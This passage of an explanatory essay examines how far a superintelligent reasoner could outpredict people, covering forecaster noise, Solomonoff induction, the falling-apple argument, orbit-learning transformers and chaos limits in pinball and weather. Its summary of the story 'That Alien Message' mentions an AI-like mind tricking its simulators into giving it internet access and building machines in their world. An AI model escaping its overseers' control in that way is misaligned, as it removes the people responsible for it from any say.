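The researchers also estimate what ordinary forecasters would need to reach a perfect score. Removing noise would account for roughly half of the improvement, removing bias for a quarter, and adding information for the last quarter. Full information here means omniscience, so the last quarter covers chance events as well as facts that somebody could have looked up. It therefore does not show the highest accuracy a forecaster could achieve.

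These shares also depend on how the researchers treat the order of the three improvements. Extra information helps little while forecasts are noisy and much more once the noise is gone, so they average over every possible order. A superintelligent reasoner would presumably have little bias or noise from the start. The model's formula gives a score of about 0.13 for a forecaster with no bias or noise who has only the untrained individuals' information. That figure is rough, because the same model implies an average of about 0.25 for those individuals, who actually averaged 0.19. Still, it suggests that removing all bias and noise would leave a large part of the error unless the reasoner also had more information.

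### The cost of rounding

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They told President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean the odds were good. Defenders of such phrases argue that world politics is too complex for exact percentages to mean anything.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, tested this argument on 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made in the Good Judgment Project. If the exact percentages were meaningless, rounding them would not make the forecasts less accurate. They divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins and rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, for example, every forecast above 67% becomes 83%. Seven bins resemble the list of phrases that US intelligence analysts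 use, three resemble low, medium and high confidence, and two resemble saying only "we judge that".

| Group | Average Brier score before rounding | Median increase with 7 bins | With 3 bins | With 2 bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Rounding to seven bins barely reduced the accuracy of untrained individuals' forecasts, so their finer distinctions carried very little information. This fits the 1981 review, which concluded that people act as if they could distinguish more degrees of uncertainty than they can. Rounding did remove some of the information in superforecasters' finer distinctions. The percentages make this loss look larger than it was in absolute terms, because superforecasters had low error scores to begin with.

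Rounding matters most near the ends of the scale. Someone who says 70% when the true chance is 73% adds only 0.0009 to an average score of about 0.20. Someone who says 5% when the true chance is 1% adds 0.0016 to a score of about 0.01, making it 16% worse. About three quarters of the forecasts in the tournament were multiples of 5%, so many people were rounding. A superintelligent reasoner that could reliably tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk would have an advantage, especially in forecasting rare disasters, where an insurer would charge five times as much for the larger risk.

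### Estimating from a few mental samples

In *The Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020) suggest that human estimates vary so much because people base them on a few remembered or imagined cases. Suppose a visitor to a village fair wonders about the chance of knocking down a coconut with one throw. She can't calculate it, but she can remember or imagine a few throws and count how many succeed. If she repeats this later, different throws will come to mind and she will give a different answer.

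Simple counting gives extreme answers when there are only a few samples. After imagining one successful throw, the visitor would have to say 100%. Zhu and colleagues propose that people correct for this. If $S$ of $N$ samples are successes, the estimate is

$$\frac{S+\beta}{N+2\beta}.$$

The correction is equivalent to adding $\beta$ imaginary successes and $\beta$ imaginary failures to the count. When $\beta$ is 1, one success in one sample gives an estimate of two thirds instead of 100%. The correction moves estimates towards 50%, which would explain why people tend to avoid answers near 0% or 100% when estimating frequencies.

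A rival theory holds that people simply count, but misremember some successes as failures and some failures as successes. This also pulls estimates towards 50%, and for most questions the two theories predict the same average answers. They differ on conditional questions, such as how likely frost is on an icy day. Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about the weather on a random day in England, and combined their answers in eight ways that should each give zero if the rival theory is right. Seven of the eight results differed from zero in the direction the sampling theory predicts. The sampling theory also best described the average answers of 40 of the 59 people, and of 52 of the 84 people in another experiment.

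The evidence is weaker for people's individual answers. The sampling theory fitted them better than its rival when the researchers assumed that people draw at most about 17 samples, but the rival did as well or better when the researchers allowed more. The experiments don't settle how many samples people draw.

### What more samples would buy

The sampling theory makes it possible to estimate what speed alone is worth. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and a person imagines it $N$ times, with each imagined case independently having a 70% chance of success. The person then states the fraction of successes, without any correction. Always saying exactly 70% would average 0.21, as with the bag of balls. The random error in the stated fraction adds its variance, $0.21/N$, so the expected Brier score is

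$$0.21 + \frac{0.21}{N} = 0.21\left(1+\frac{1}{N}\right).$$

With one sample the score is 0.42, and with five it is 0.252. All five samples will be successes about 17% of the time, and the person will then say 100%, which is one way noise can produce overconfidence. A mind that works 100 times as fast could draw 500 samples in the same time and would score 0.2104, removing 99% of the penalty for noise. Another hundredfold increase in speed would improve the score by only about 0.0004, because no number of samples can bring it below 0.21.

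People can reduce this noise in other ways. With the correction, and $\beta$ equal to 1, five samples give 0.235 instead of 0.252. The correction makes estimates worse when events are rare, since an event with a true chance of 1% would get an average estimate of 15%. People can also pool their answers. If a hundred people each drew five independent samples from the same correct picture of the world, the average of their estimates would be as good as the fast mind's. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that simple averaging of real forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more elaborate statistical methods also reduced bias and extracted more information.

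The example assumes that the samples are independent, but recalling one memory tends to bring up similar ones. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) includes this effect in a later version of the theory. If neighbouring samples had a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fell by a tenth with each further step, 500 samples would reduce noise only as much as about 26 independent ones. The score would be 0.218, so a fast mind would still remove most of the noise.

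A more serious omission is that mental samples come from a person's picture of the world, which may be wrong. Suppose an event is 90% likely according to that picture, but its true chance is 70%. Taking more samples only brings the estimate closer to 90%. With 500 samples, the score is 0.250, almost the same as for someone with an accurate picture and only five samples.

A superintelligent reasoner could instead use its extra time to work out consequences that people have missed, compare its past forecasts with what happened, or consider explanations that nobody has thought of. Any of these might correct its picture of the situation, but the formula includes none of them. The formula also treats the 70% as fixed, although a new fact can change it, as learning the depot did in the train example. A forecaster who doesn't know the depot could imagine a million trains and still not know where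 the next one is coming from.

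## The falling apple: how much could be inferred from very little data

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that people also miss nearly all of what follows from the facts they do have. In his best-known example, a superintelligence watching a falling apple on a webcam would be considering Einstein's theory of gravity by the third frame.

### A message in the stars

He makes the argument in a short story, *That Alien Message*, from Read the Sequences. The story is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day, stars across the galaxy start becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer, one star each second. People read the changes as a message in binary.

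The bits fall into groups of 32, and after 16,384 bits, or about four and a half hours, the sequence roughly repeats. This suggests a grid with 512 groups in each row. The stars stop after 256 rows, which takes about seven weeks. The whole message is half a megabyte, the size of a small photograph.

Scientists study this single frame for ten years. The pattern changes less along the rows than from one row to the next, which they wouldn't expect in an ordinary flat picture. They are left with two theories. One is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, with three dimensions of one kind and two of another. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, a set of cells that change according to fixed rules. Teachers show talented students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224, to guard against theories that merely fit the data.

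The second frame arrives after ten years, and its first 128 bits alone discredit the leading automaton theories. Some of the objects have moved, so physicists write equations for their motion. The third frame, another ten years later, gives information about acceleration, which leads to a major revision. The fourth adds little, and the next three look almost exactly as predicted.

The humans in the story stand for an artificial intelligence. The senders seem to be running our universe as a simulation, and they are less clever than people and think far more slowly. People eventually trick the senders into giving them internet access and build machines in the senders' world. This takes three of the senders' days, or half a billion human years, from when the senders start talking to people.

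These figures make the humans about 60 billion times as fast as the senders, far more than the factors of 10,000 and a million in Bostrom's examples. Ten years for the humans would be about five thousandths of a second for the senders, who would see the frames as fast video. The argument doesn't depend on such an extreme speed, because a slower mind could save the frames and study them later. At 10,000 times human speed, ten years of human thought would take about nine hours.

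Yudkowsky describes the observer as a "Bayesian superintelligence", meaning that it assigns probabilities to many hypotheses and revises those probabilities correctly as data arrives. General relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Yudkowsky claims that the observer would have this theory under direct consideration by the third frame of the falling apple, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics". He adds that the observer might guess the theory from the first frame if it could also see a bent blade of grass.

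Yudkowsky's main reason is that much of the work needs no observations. Bernhard Riemann, for example, worked out the geometry of curved spaces decades before Einstein needed it. One objection is that the people in the story could borrow ideas from the physics of their own world, while a mind that had seen only webcam footage could not. Yudkowsky replies that mathematicians would have invented projections from three dimensions onto two even if they had never seen a three-dimensional object. He is probably right that pure thought could supply the mathematical tools, but it is less clear that the observer could work out which of them to use by thought alone.

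### Counting evidence in bits

A bit is a larger unit of evidence than the decibel. One bit doubles the odds, which is about 3 decibels. A hypothesis that starts with odds of $2^{-K}$ therefore needs $K$ bits to reach even odds:

$$2^{-K}\times 2^{K}=1.$$

For example, odds of one in a billion are about $2^{-30}$, so 30 bits of evidence would make the hypothesis as likely as not.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what a reasoner can learn from data, since one extra bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. A reasoner who eliminated half each time could pick out one of a billion equally likely hypotheses after 30 bits, while one who eliminated only a quarter each time would need about 72. He argues that people assume the limit is close to what they can do themselves, when it may be far higher.

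The raw figures seem to support him. A low-resolution webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel, contains 7.4 million bits, so three frames contain 22 million. The basic equations of physics would probably take far fewer bits to write down.

But most of those 22 million bits are redundant, since neighbouring pixels and successive frames are nearly alike. Yudkowsky notes that a redundant message can't convey more information than its compressed version. And however large the files are, the frames favour one theory over another only if the two theories give those frames different probabilities.

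When the evidence favors neither of two theories, their ranking depends on the odds they started with. One way to set those odds is with a simplicity prior, which gives theories with shorter descriptions more probability before any evidence. In the usual version, each extra bit of description halves the probability, so a theory that takes 1,010 bits to describe starts out about a thousand times less likely than one that takes 1,000.

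### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff described a method of prediction that uses every hypothesis a computer could run. Yudkowsky treats it as the theoretical limit on what anyone could learn from data. The method, now called Solomonoff induction, treats everything observed so far as a string of bits, $x$. It considers every program whose output begins with $x$ and gives a program of length $\ell$ a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, which is the chance of writing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The total weight is

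$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,\text{output begins with }x}2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 equals the share of this weight that belongs to programs whose next output is 1. After a long run of 0101, for example, a very short program that repeats "01" has most of the weight, so the method assigns a high probability to the pattern continuing.

When the data contains no chance, it is fairly easy to see why this works. Suppose the shortest program that produces the sequence has 1,000 bits. It never makes a wrong prediction, so it always keeps its weight of $2^{-1000}$. Whenever the method gives the correct next bit a probability of one half or less, it then discards programs holding at least half of the total weight, because they predicted the wrong bit. The total starts at no more than 1 and can't fall below $2^{-1000}$, so this can happen at most 1,000 times, however long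 the sequence is. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors on the order of the length of the shortest program.

Solomonoff proved a more general result in 1978, which also covers sequences that involve chance. Let $\mu_t$ be the true chance that bit number $t$ is a 1, given the earlier bits, and let $M_t$ be the probability that the method predicts. If the shortest program for calculating the true chances has $K$ bits, then

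$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[(M_t-\mu_t)^2\right]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K.$$

Each term is the penalty for misstating a chance, $(q-p)^2$, in the Brier score formula. When $K$ is 1,000, the expected total over an endless sequence is at most about 347, which averages less than 0.00035 per prediction over the first million. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that the proof assumes only that some computable probability distribution generates the data.

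The bound guarantees little about short sequences. Each penalty is at most 1, so a total of 347 allows hundreds of completely wrong predictions at the start. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* therefore uses the result to justify applying the method to long sequences of low complexity.

No computer could carry out the method in full, and *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) calls $M$ "incomputable". Finding the weights requires knowing which programs go on to produce the observed data. Some programs run for ever without producing anything more, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all programs that never finish. Running every program for longer and longer gives estimates that approach the right answer, but nobody can tell how close they are. Trying every string of 1,000 bits would also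 be impractical, because there are about $10^{301}$ of them.

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in, which theorists call the reference machine. Suppose a translator between two languages takes 2,000 bits. Any program in one language has an equivalent in the other at most 2,000 bits longer, and changing languages adds no more than 693 to the bound. This hardly matters over an endless sequence, but with only three frames of video, a 2,000-bit difference can easily reverse the ranking of two theories.

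Whether general relativity counts as simpler than Newton's law of gravity depends on what is already built into the language used to write them. Einstein's equation fits on one line in the notation of curved geometry. Newton's law also fits on one line, but it assumes flat space. Someone could even design a language in which general relativity is a single instruction. Watching an apple fall can't show which language to use.

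### What three frames of an apple contain

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the claim about fifteen years after the story appeared. titotal takes it to mean that a superintelligence would give Newton's gravity a high probability after three frames of a falling apple, and would find general relativity fairly likely after one frame of an apple and one of grass. The relativity part is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote. titotal acknowledges other readings but argues that just writing down an equation doesn't count for much, since a monkey at a typewriter could do it.

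titotal agrees that the first few images would teach the observer a great deal. One image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. If the apple has turned slightly by the second, points near its centre have moved further across the picture than points near its edge. Some markings have also disappeared on one side while others have appeared on the opposite side. All this suggests a solid object in three dimensions.

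With a third frame, the observer can measure acceleration. At 30 frames a second, an apple falling from rest drops about half a centimetre between the first and second frames and 1.6 centimetres between the second and third. But any three heights at equal intervals fit some constant acceleration exactly, so the observer needs a fourth frame to test whether the acceleration is constant. After a few more, each new frame adds very little, and titotal asks what frame 21 could reveal that the first 20 had not.

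An observer that is sure the apple accelerates steadily still doesn't know why. Perhaps the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or objects naturally speed up unless something stops them. The camera might be in a spaceship that is accelerating upwards. Newton's explanation requires a mass outside the picture about 10^25 times the apple's. titotal argues that Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, counts heavily against this explanation.

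That objection partly confuses size with complexity. Under Solomonoff's prior, a planet isn't improbable just because it is huge, since a few dozen bits can specify a very large number. But the observer would still have to specify the planet's mass and distance as well as the law of attraction, while a rule that everything accelerates downwards needs none of this. If the extra description takes 50 bits, Newton's theory starts out about a million billion times less likely than the simple rule. The three frames can't offset this, because both theories predict the same fall.

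A longer video of two apples wouldn't help either. They would fall side by side without visibly approaching each other, which on its face is evidence against the idea that masses attract. For two apples of 100 grams half a metre apart, Newton's law gives an attraction of about $2.7\times10^{-12}$ newtons. If no other forces acted on them, each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in the 1790s, he needed balls of up to 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

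The observer also has no evidence that gravity weakens with distance. Under Newton's law, the pull falls with the square of the distance from the Earth's centre, but over a drop of one metre it changes by only about one part in three million. An inverse-square law is natural in three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly covers an area that grows with the square of the distance. This is a good reason to prefer that law once we know that masses attract each other, but it is not evidence that they do.

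Distinguishing general relativity from Newton's theory is harder still. At the Earth's surface, their predictions typically differ by about one part in a billion. Over the 2 centimetres that the apple falls in three frames, the difference is less than the width of an atom, and a slightly different value for the strength of gravity would hide it. Historically, the evidence came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and the Sun bends passing starlight by about a two-thousandth of a degree.

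The bent blade of grass adds a little evidence, since it shows that something pulls the blade downwards even when nothing in the picture is moving. But the shape of the bend depends on how the blade's weight compares with its stiffness, so the same picture could show light, floppy grass or heavy, stiff grass. titotal points out that the stiffness comes from structures inside the plant that a webcam can't see.

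Some readers suggested that the observer could learn more from the light than from the fall, because the colours might reveal how light works, and studying light helped lead Einstein to relativity. But an ordinary webcam records only three numbers for each point, for red, green and blue. These are far too few to reconstruct a spectrum, and titotal doubts that an observer with no concept of temperature could interpret one anyway.

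titotal also reveals that both of the example pictures came from computer graphics, made with software that included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's. An observer who confidently deduced either theory from them would have been wrong about how the pictures arose. This doesn't show that such pictures contain no information about the real world, since the artists were imitating real apples and real grass. But it adds another hypothesis that fits the frames perfectly, and the observer can't rule it out.

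### What a reasoner could work out in practice

Solomonoff induction draws every conclusion the data supports, however much calculation that takes. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist who has worked at Amazon and Google Brain, argues that no real mind could come close. It distinguishes the most that anyone could infer from the data and what a mind can infer in a limited number of steps. The author doubts that three frames are enough to discover gravity, and says that even if they were, a superintelligence that started with no knowledge would not discover it.

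One of the essay's examples is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities. As with the product of two primes, the data contains the answer, but for 200 cities there are more than $10^{372}$ routes to compare. According to the essay, solving it exactly for a couple of hundred cities would take longer than the lifetime of the universe, even on computers millions of times more powerful than today's.

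Cleverer methods do far better than checking the routes one by one. In 2006, mathematicians found a route through 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest by ruling out vast numbers of routes at once. Some cases remain very hard, and no known method is fast for all of them. Still, the example shows that the time a simple method needs is a poor guide to what a better reasoner could do.

The essay's main argument is that knowledge has to accumulate in order. A child learns to add before learning to multiply, and a mind can skip steps only by reusing something it already knows. An observer that started out well suited to discovering gravity would have some of the knowledge it needed built in.

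One reader cited AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that received only the rules of chess, Go and shogi and taught itself to play them better than any human. The author answered a similar point by saying that millions of practice games take a great deal of processing, so this was not a shortcut. Both are right, because a fast machine can do that much processing in an afternoon. But AlphaZero could generate as many games as it needed because it had the rules. An observer that doesn't know the rules of its world can't create new evidence about them by playing against itself.

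Another reader suggested that a superintelligence could keep millions of theories in mind at once and act on all of them, weighted by probability. The author objected that it would still have to construct each theory first. That requirement limits how many theories it can hold, but it doesn't show that general relativity would be missing.

### Considering, favouring and knowing a theory

It seems plausible that a superintelligent reasoner would consider general relativity if it had enough time and knew a great deal of mathematics. Einstein started from the observation that a person in a closed box can't tell gravity from the box's acceleration. An observer watching the video of the apple likewise can't tell a planet from an accelerating spaceship. A mind that had already explored curved geometry might well notice the connection, though nobody can show that it would by the third frame.

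The observer would have little reason to favour general relativity. If the theory took 200 bits more to describe than a rival that predicted the same pixels, its odds against that rival would be about $10^{-60}$, whether the observer had seen three frames or three billion. It could start ahead only if the language used to describe the theories happened to make it shorter. Yudkowsky was therefore right to add that it might not be the dominant hypothesis. By titotal's argument, Newton's theory of gravity probably wouldn't be dominant either, because a simple rule about falling would explain the frames just as well. The observer certainly wouldn't know that general relativity is true.

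Considering a theory is still more useful than titotal's monkey example suggests, because it shows a reasoner what to look for. Someone who has worked out both Einstein's and Newton's theories knows to look at starlight passing near the Sun, because Einstein's predicts a shift of 1.75 arcseconds and Newton's predicts half as much. If astronomers measure 1.75 with a typical error of 0.15, this one result favours Einstein's theory by about 25 million to one, or nearly 25 bits. Similarly, after the people in the story spend ten years preparing theories, they need only 128 bits of the second frame to choose between them.

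### A model that predicted orbits without Newton's law

Real systems learn from far more than three frames, so researchers can check whether accurate prediction leads these systems to the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this on planetary motion. They compare the problem to the step from Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, to Newton, who explained those ellipses with a force.

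The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, to predict the next position. The data came to 20 billion tokens, the units a transformer reads. The model had 109 million adjustable parameters, about as many as a small language model from 2019.

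For solar systems outside its training data, the model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that the planet would stay where it was. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

To find out whether the model had learned anything like Newton's law, the researchers trained it further to predict gravitational force. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits in our own solar system and asked it to fill in the rest. Its answers were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the model's answers. In Newton's formula, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search instead found a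 different formula for each of five samples, including $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance.

A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the test itself did not cause the failure. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned rules of thumb that worked for predicting positions but did not carry over to forces.

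They also tested three leading language models of the time, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions at 450 moments, with the force at only ten of them, and had to estimate the force at the rest. Most results were poor, even though these models had surely read about Newton's law. But nobody told them that the numbers they were estimating were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems.

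The main experiment's result is less surprising because the training data contained no evidence for choosing between Kepler's rules and Newton's law. The researchers left out the planets' pull on one another because it was tiny, so every simulated planet followed a perfect ellipse. Kepler's rules and Newton's law predict the same positions for such orbits. In our own solar system the planets do disturb each other, which is why Clairaut could improve the predicted date for Halley's comet.

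### Replies to the orbit experiment

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. Nothing in the tokens initially showed which intervals were close together, and the model never fully learned this in training. Without an accurate map of space, it could hardly work out distances, let alone a law that depends on them.

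Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers ordinary numerical coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They also varied how many past positions a model was given. A model given only the last two positions represented the force almost exactly in its internal state, matching 99.9% of the force's variation. A model given 100 positions represented the shape of the ellipse almost as precisely, but the force less well.

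The model that was given more past positions made better predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating forces from two positions. Training for accuracy alone would therefore have favoured Kepler's approach. To get Newton's, Liu and colleagues restricted the model to two positions, a limit they chose because they already knew the form of Newton's law. This supports the essay's point that a useful starting bias is a kind of knowledge.

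Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the further training in the original test destroyed the knowledge the test was meant to reveal. They repeated the experiment without further training and used a simple linear formula to estimate the force from the model's internal activity. On new solar systems, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After further training like that used by Vafa and colleagues, the correlation was 0.05. Every example in that training had a star of the same mass, which may have caused the model to lose information that the new task didn't require.

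This shows that the model contained information about the force, but not that it used Newton's law. The readings were off by about 25% on average, and the formula the researchers extracted contained an inverse-square term along with terms that don't belong in Newton's law. The researchers also had to know about forces to look for them. Vafa and colleagues had warned that a model's internal activity may reveal many quantities that the model doesn't rely on in new tasks.

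*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a more encouraging result. It trained six video models on 5,206 clips of a hanging lamp in an earthquake, about 1.5 million frames, without giving them the laws of motion. A real pendulum takes about 7% longer to complete a swing when released from 60 degrees than from 10, and this effect was barely present in the clips. Five of the six models still reproduced it when they first saw two seconds of motion. When they saw only a single frame, just one model did, and not in every run. In one case, the lamp hung motionless at an angle. The models had learned how a pendulum behaves, but they often failed to apply this when they had very little data to start from.

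Solomonoff's predictor would have learned to predict the orbits easily, because it gives short programs most of the weight from the start, and either Kepler's rules or Newton's law make a short program compared with 20 billion tokens. A trained network has no such guarantee, even if it imitates the ideal predictor closely. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that a predictor can be extremely close to the ideal on average and still do very badly in particular worlds. Its errors can be confined to histories to which the ideal predictor assigns very low probability, where they hardly affect the average. In a world that always produces one of those histories, the total error can grow exponentially with the length of the world's shortest program, while the ideal predictor's error grows at most in proportion to it. This is a worst case, and the errors may be much smaller in most worlds,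 but it means that good average performance during training is weak evidence about how a predictor will do in conditions it has rarely met.

A reasoner that can choose its own observations depends less on the data it happens to receive. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) tests language models in invented worlds where they can run experiments. In one two-dimensional world, gravity weakens in proportion to distance instead of its square. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was allowed up to 16 rounds of experiments there and found the correct law. It had already learned a great deal of physics, but it could also place particles where rival laws predicted different motions, which nobody can do with a recording of an apple.

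## Pinball and weather: prediction when small errors grow

A reasoner can know exactly which laws apply and still be unable to predict what will happen. The laws that govern a bouncing steel ball are simple, and physicists have known them for centuries, but nobody can predict where a pinball will be after a few dozen bounces. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) use such cases to argue that even a mind with unlimited thinking power would predict some things badly.

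Heninger and Johnson question the common assumption that there is "ample headroom" above humans at almost every task. Some tasks are so easy that there is no room to improve. A careful adult already plays tic-tac-toe perfectly, for example. Other tasks are so hard that even a superintelligent reasoner would do little better than a person. Heninger and Johnson argue that we can prove this second limit when a task depends on predicting a chaotic system, in which small differences in the starting state grow exponentially with time. They accept that many other tasks leave plenty of room for improvement.

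### The horizon of a prediction

Suppose a reasoner measures the starting state of a chaotic system with a small error $\delta$. After a time $t$, the error has grown to about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the rate at which errors grow in that system. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error at which the prediction is still useful. The prediction stops being useful at the time $T$ when $\delta e^{\lambda T}=\Delta$, and solving for $T$ gives the horizon:

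$$T=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

Measuring ten times more accurately replaces $\delta$ with $\delta/10$, so the new horizon is

$$\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{10\,\Delta}{\delta}=T+\frac{\ln 10}{\lambda}.$$

The gain from a tenfold improvement in measurement is the same however good the measurements already were. If errors double every day, $\lambda$ is 0.69 per day and the gain is 3.3 days. A thousandfold improvement adds 10 days, and a millionfold improvement adds only 20.

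A better mind could reduce $\delta$ by designing finer instruments or by inferring the starting state more accurately from the measurements it has, but better reasoning alone can't reduce $\lambda$, which is a property of the system. The formula also assumes that the reasoner knows the laws perfectly and calculates without error. A mistake in the laws or the calculation adds a new error, which grows like the initial one.

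### Twelve bounces

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) analyses a simplified game. Three round disks form a triangle near the top of a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. Each disk has a radius $R$ of 2 centimetres, and the gap $L$ between disks is 5 centimetres.

Imagine two possible paths for the ball, parallel and a tiny distance $db_0$ apart. They strike the first disk at slightly different points, where its curved edge faces in slightly different directions. If a path would pass the disk's centre at a distance $b$, it strikes the edge at an angle $\theta$ given by $b=R\sin\theta$. The two angles therefore differ by $d\theta=db_0/(R\cos\theta)$, which is at least $db_0/R$. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so the two paths leave the disk with an angle of $2\,d\theta$ between them. By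 the time they have crossed the gap, their separation is

$$db_1\ \ge\ 2L\,d\theta\ \ge\ \frac{2L}{R}\,db_0=5\,db_0.$$

Every bounce multiplies the error by at least five. Heninger starts with an error of $10^{-10}$ metres, about the diameter of an atom. After 12 bounces it has grown by a factor of $5^{12}$, or 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one path hits the centre of the next disk, the other misses it. The horizon formula gives about the same answer. With time counted in bounces, $\lambda$ is $\ln 5$, or 1.61, and an error of $10^{-10}$ metres reaches 2 centimetres after 11.9 bounces.

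A player who could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre could predict its path about three bounces ahead. Placing it a million times more precisely would therefore add fewer than nine bounces.

Heninger says that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle makes it impossible to place the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. That limit seems too strict. The principle sets a minimum for the product of the uncertainties in an object's position and velocity, and the minimum is smaller for heavier objects. For an 80-gram ball that takes a twentieth of a second to cross the gap, it would allow a starting error as small as about $10^{-17}$ metres, which gives a horizon of 22 bounces. The vibration of atoms in the ball and the disks would probably make prediction fail sooner. But Heninger's argument still holds, because making the starting error ten million times smaller adds only ten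 bounces.

Using quantum mechanics for the whole calculation doesn't help either. Heninger explains that the ball's wave function spreads out at each bounce, just as the error does, until it covers the whole board. The calculation then gives a probability for each place the ball might be, and nobody knows how to predict which one it will be.

### Why the weather may have a fixed limit

The horizon formula sets no absolute limit, since $T$ keeps growing as measurements improve. In 1969, the American meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that weather forecasts do have one, because any starting error, however small, will ruin the forecast within a fixed time.

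His argument relies on weather having features of many sizes, from gusts and single clouds to systems that cover a continent. Errors in the small features grow fastest, and they then spread to larger ones. Suppose, to take round numbers, that errors need five days to spread from the second-largest features to the largest, three days for the step below that, 1.8 days for the next, and so on, with each step taking 60% as long as the one above it. Someone who removes all errors except those in the tiniest gusts gains less time with each step down, and the total never exceeds

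$$5+3+1.8+\dots=\frac{5}{1-0.6}=12.5\ \text{days}.$$

In terms of the horizon formula, $\lambda$ gets larger as $\delta$ gets smaller, so each tenfold improvement adds less time than the one before.

In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) describe how tiny errors grow in detailed simulations. They first grow in storm clouds and scramble the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. Waves in the air and winds flowing out of the cloud tops then spread the errors over larger areas. After about two weeks, the errors affect even the largest weather patterns on the planet.

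The usual two-week estimate is older than Lorenz's argument. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who used an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Later researchers ran more detailed models twice from almost identical starting states, compared the runs as they diverged, and found limits of about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. Another group estimated that cutting starting errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to about 15 days.

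Heninger and Johnson say that weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when they do worse than historical averages for the place and season. If the limit on useful forecasts is about two weeks, a superintelligent reasoner with nearly perfect instruments would extend them by less than a week.

### Forecasts from networks that never learned the equations

A physical weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and solves the equations for moving air. An AI weather model is a neural network trained on about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state, usually 6 to 24 hours ahead. It makes longer forecasts by feeding each output back in as the next input.

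By 2026, AI weather models were beating the best physical models on many common measures of accuracy, according to Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*. The AI models also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, according to Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*. But physical models still do better on record-breaking extremes, because the AI models have no precedent for them in their training data.

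The success of neural networks at weather forecasting surprised many experts. By one earlier estimate, forecasting from past data alone would require about $10^{30}$ years of records. That estimate assumed the forecaster would search for a past day almost identical to today and expect the same weather to follow. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that neural networks are more efficient because they learn general patterns and can apply what happened in one region to another. The estimate therefore applied only to one method, just as the time needed to check every route in the travelling salesman problem is a limit only on solving it that way.

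### Testing AI models with tiny errors

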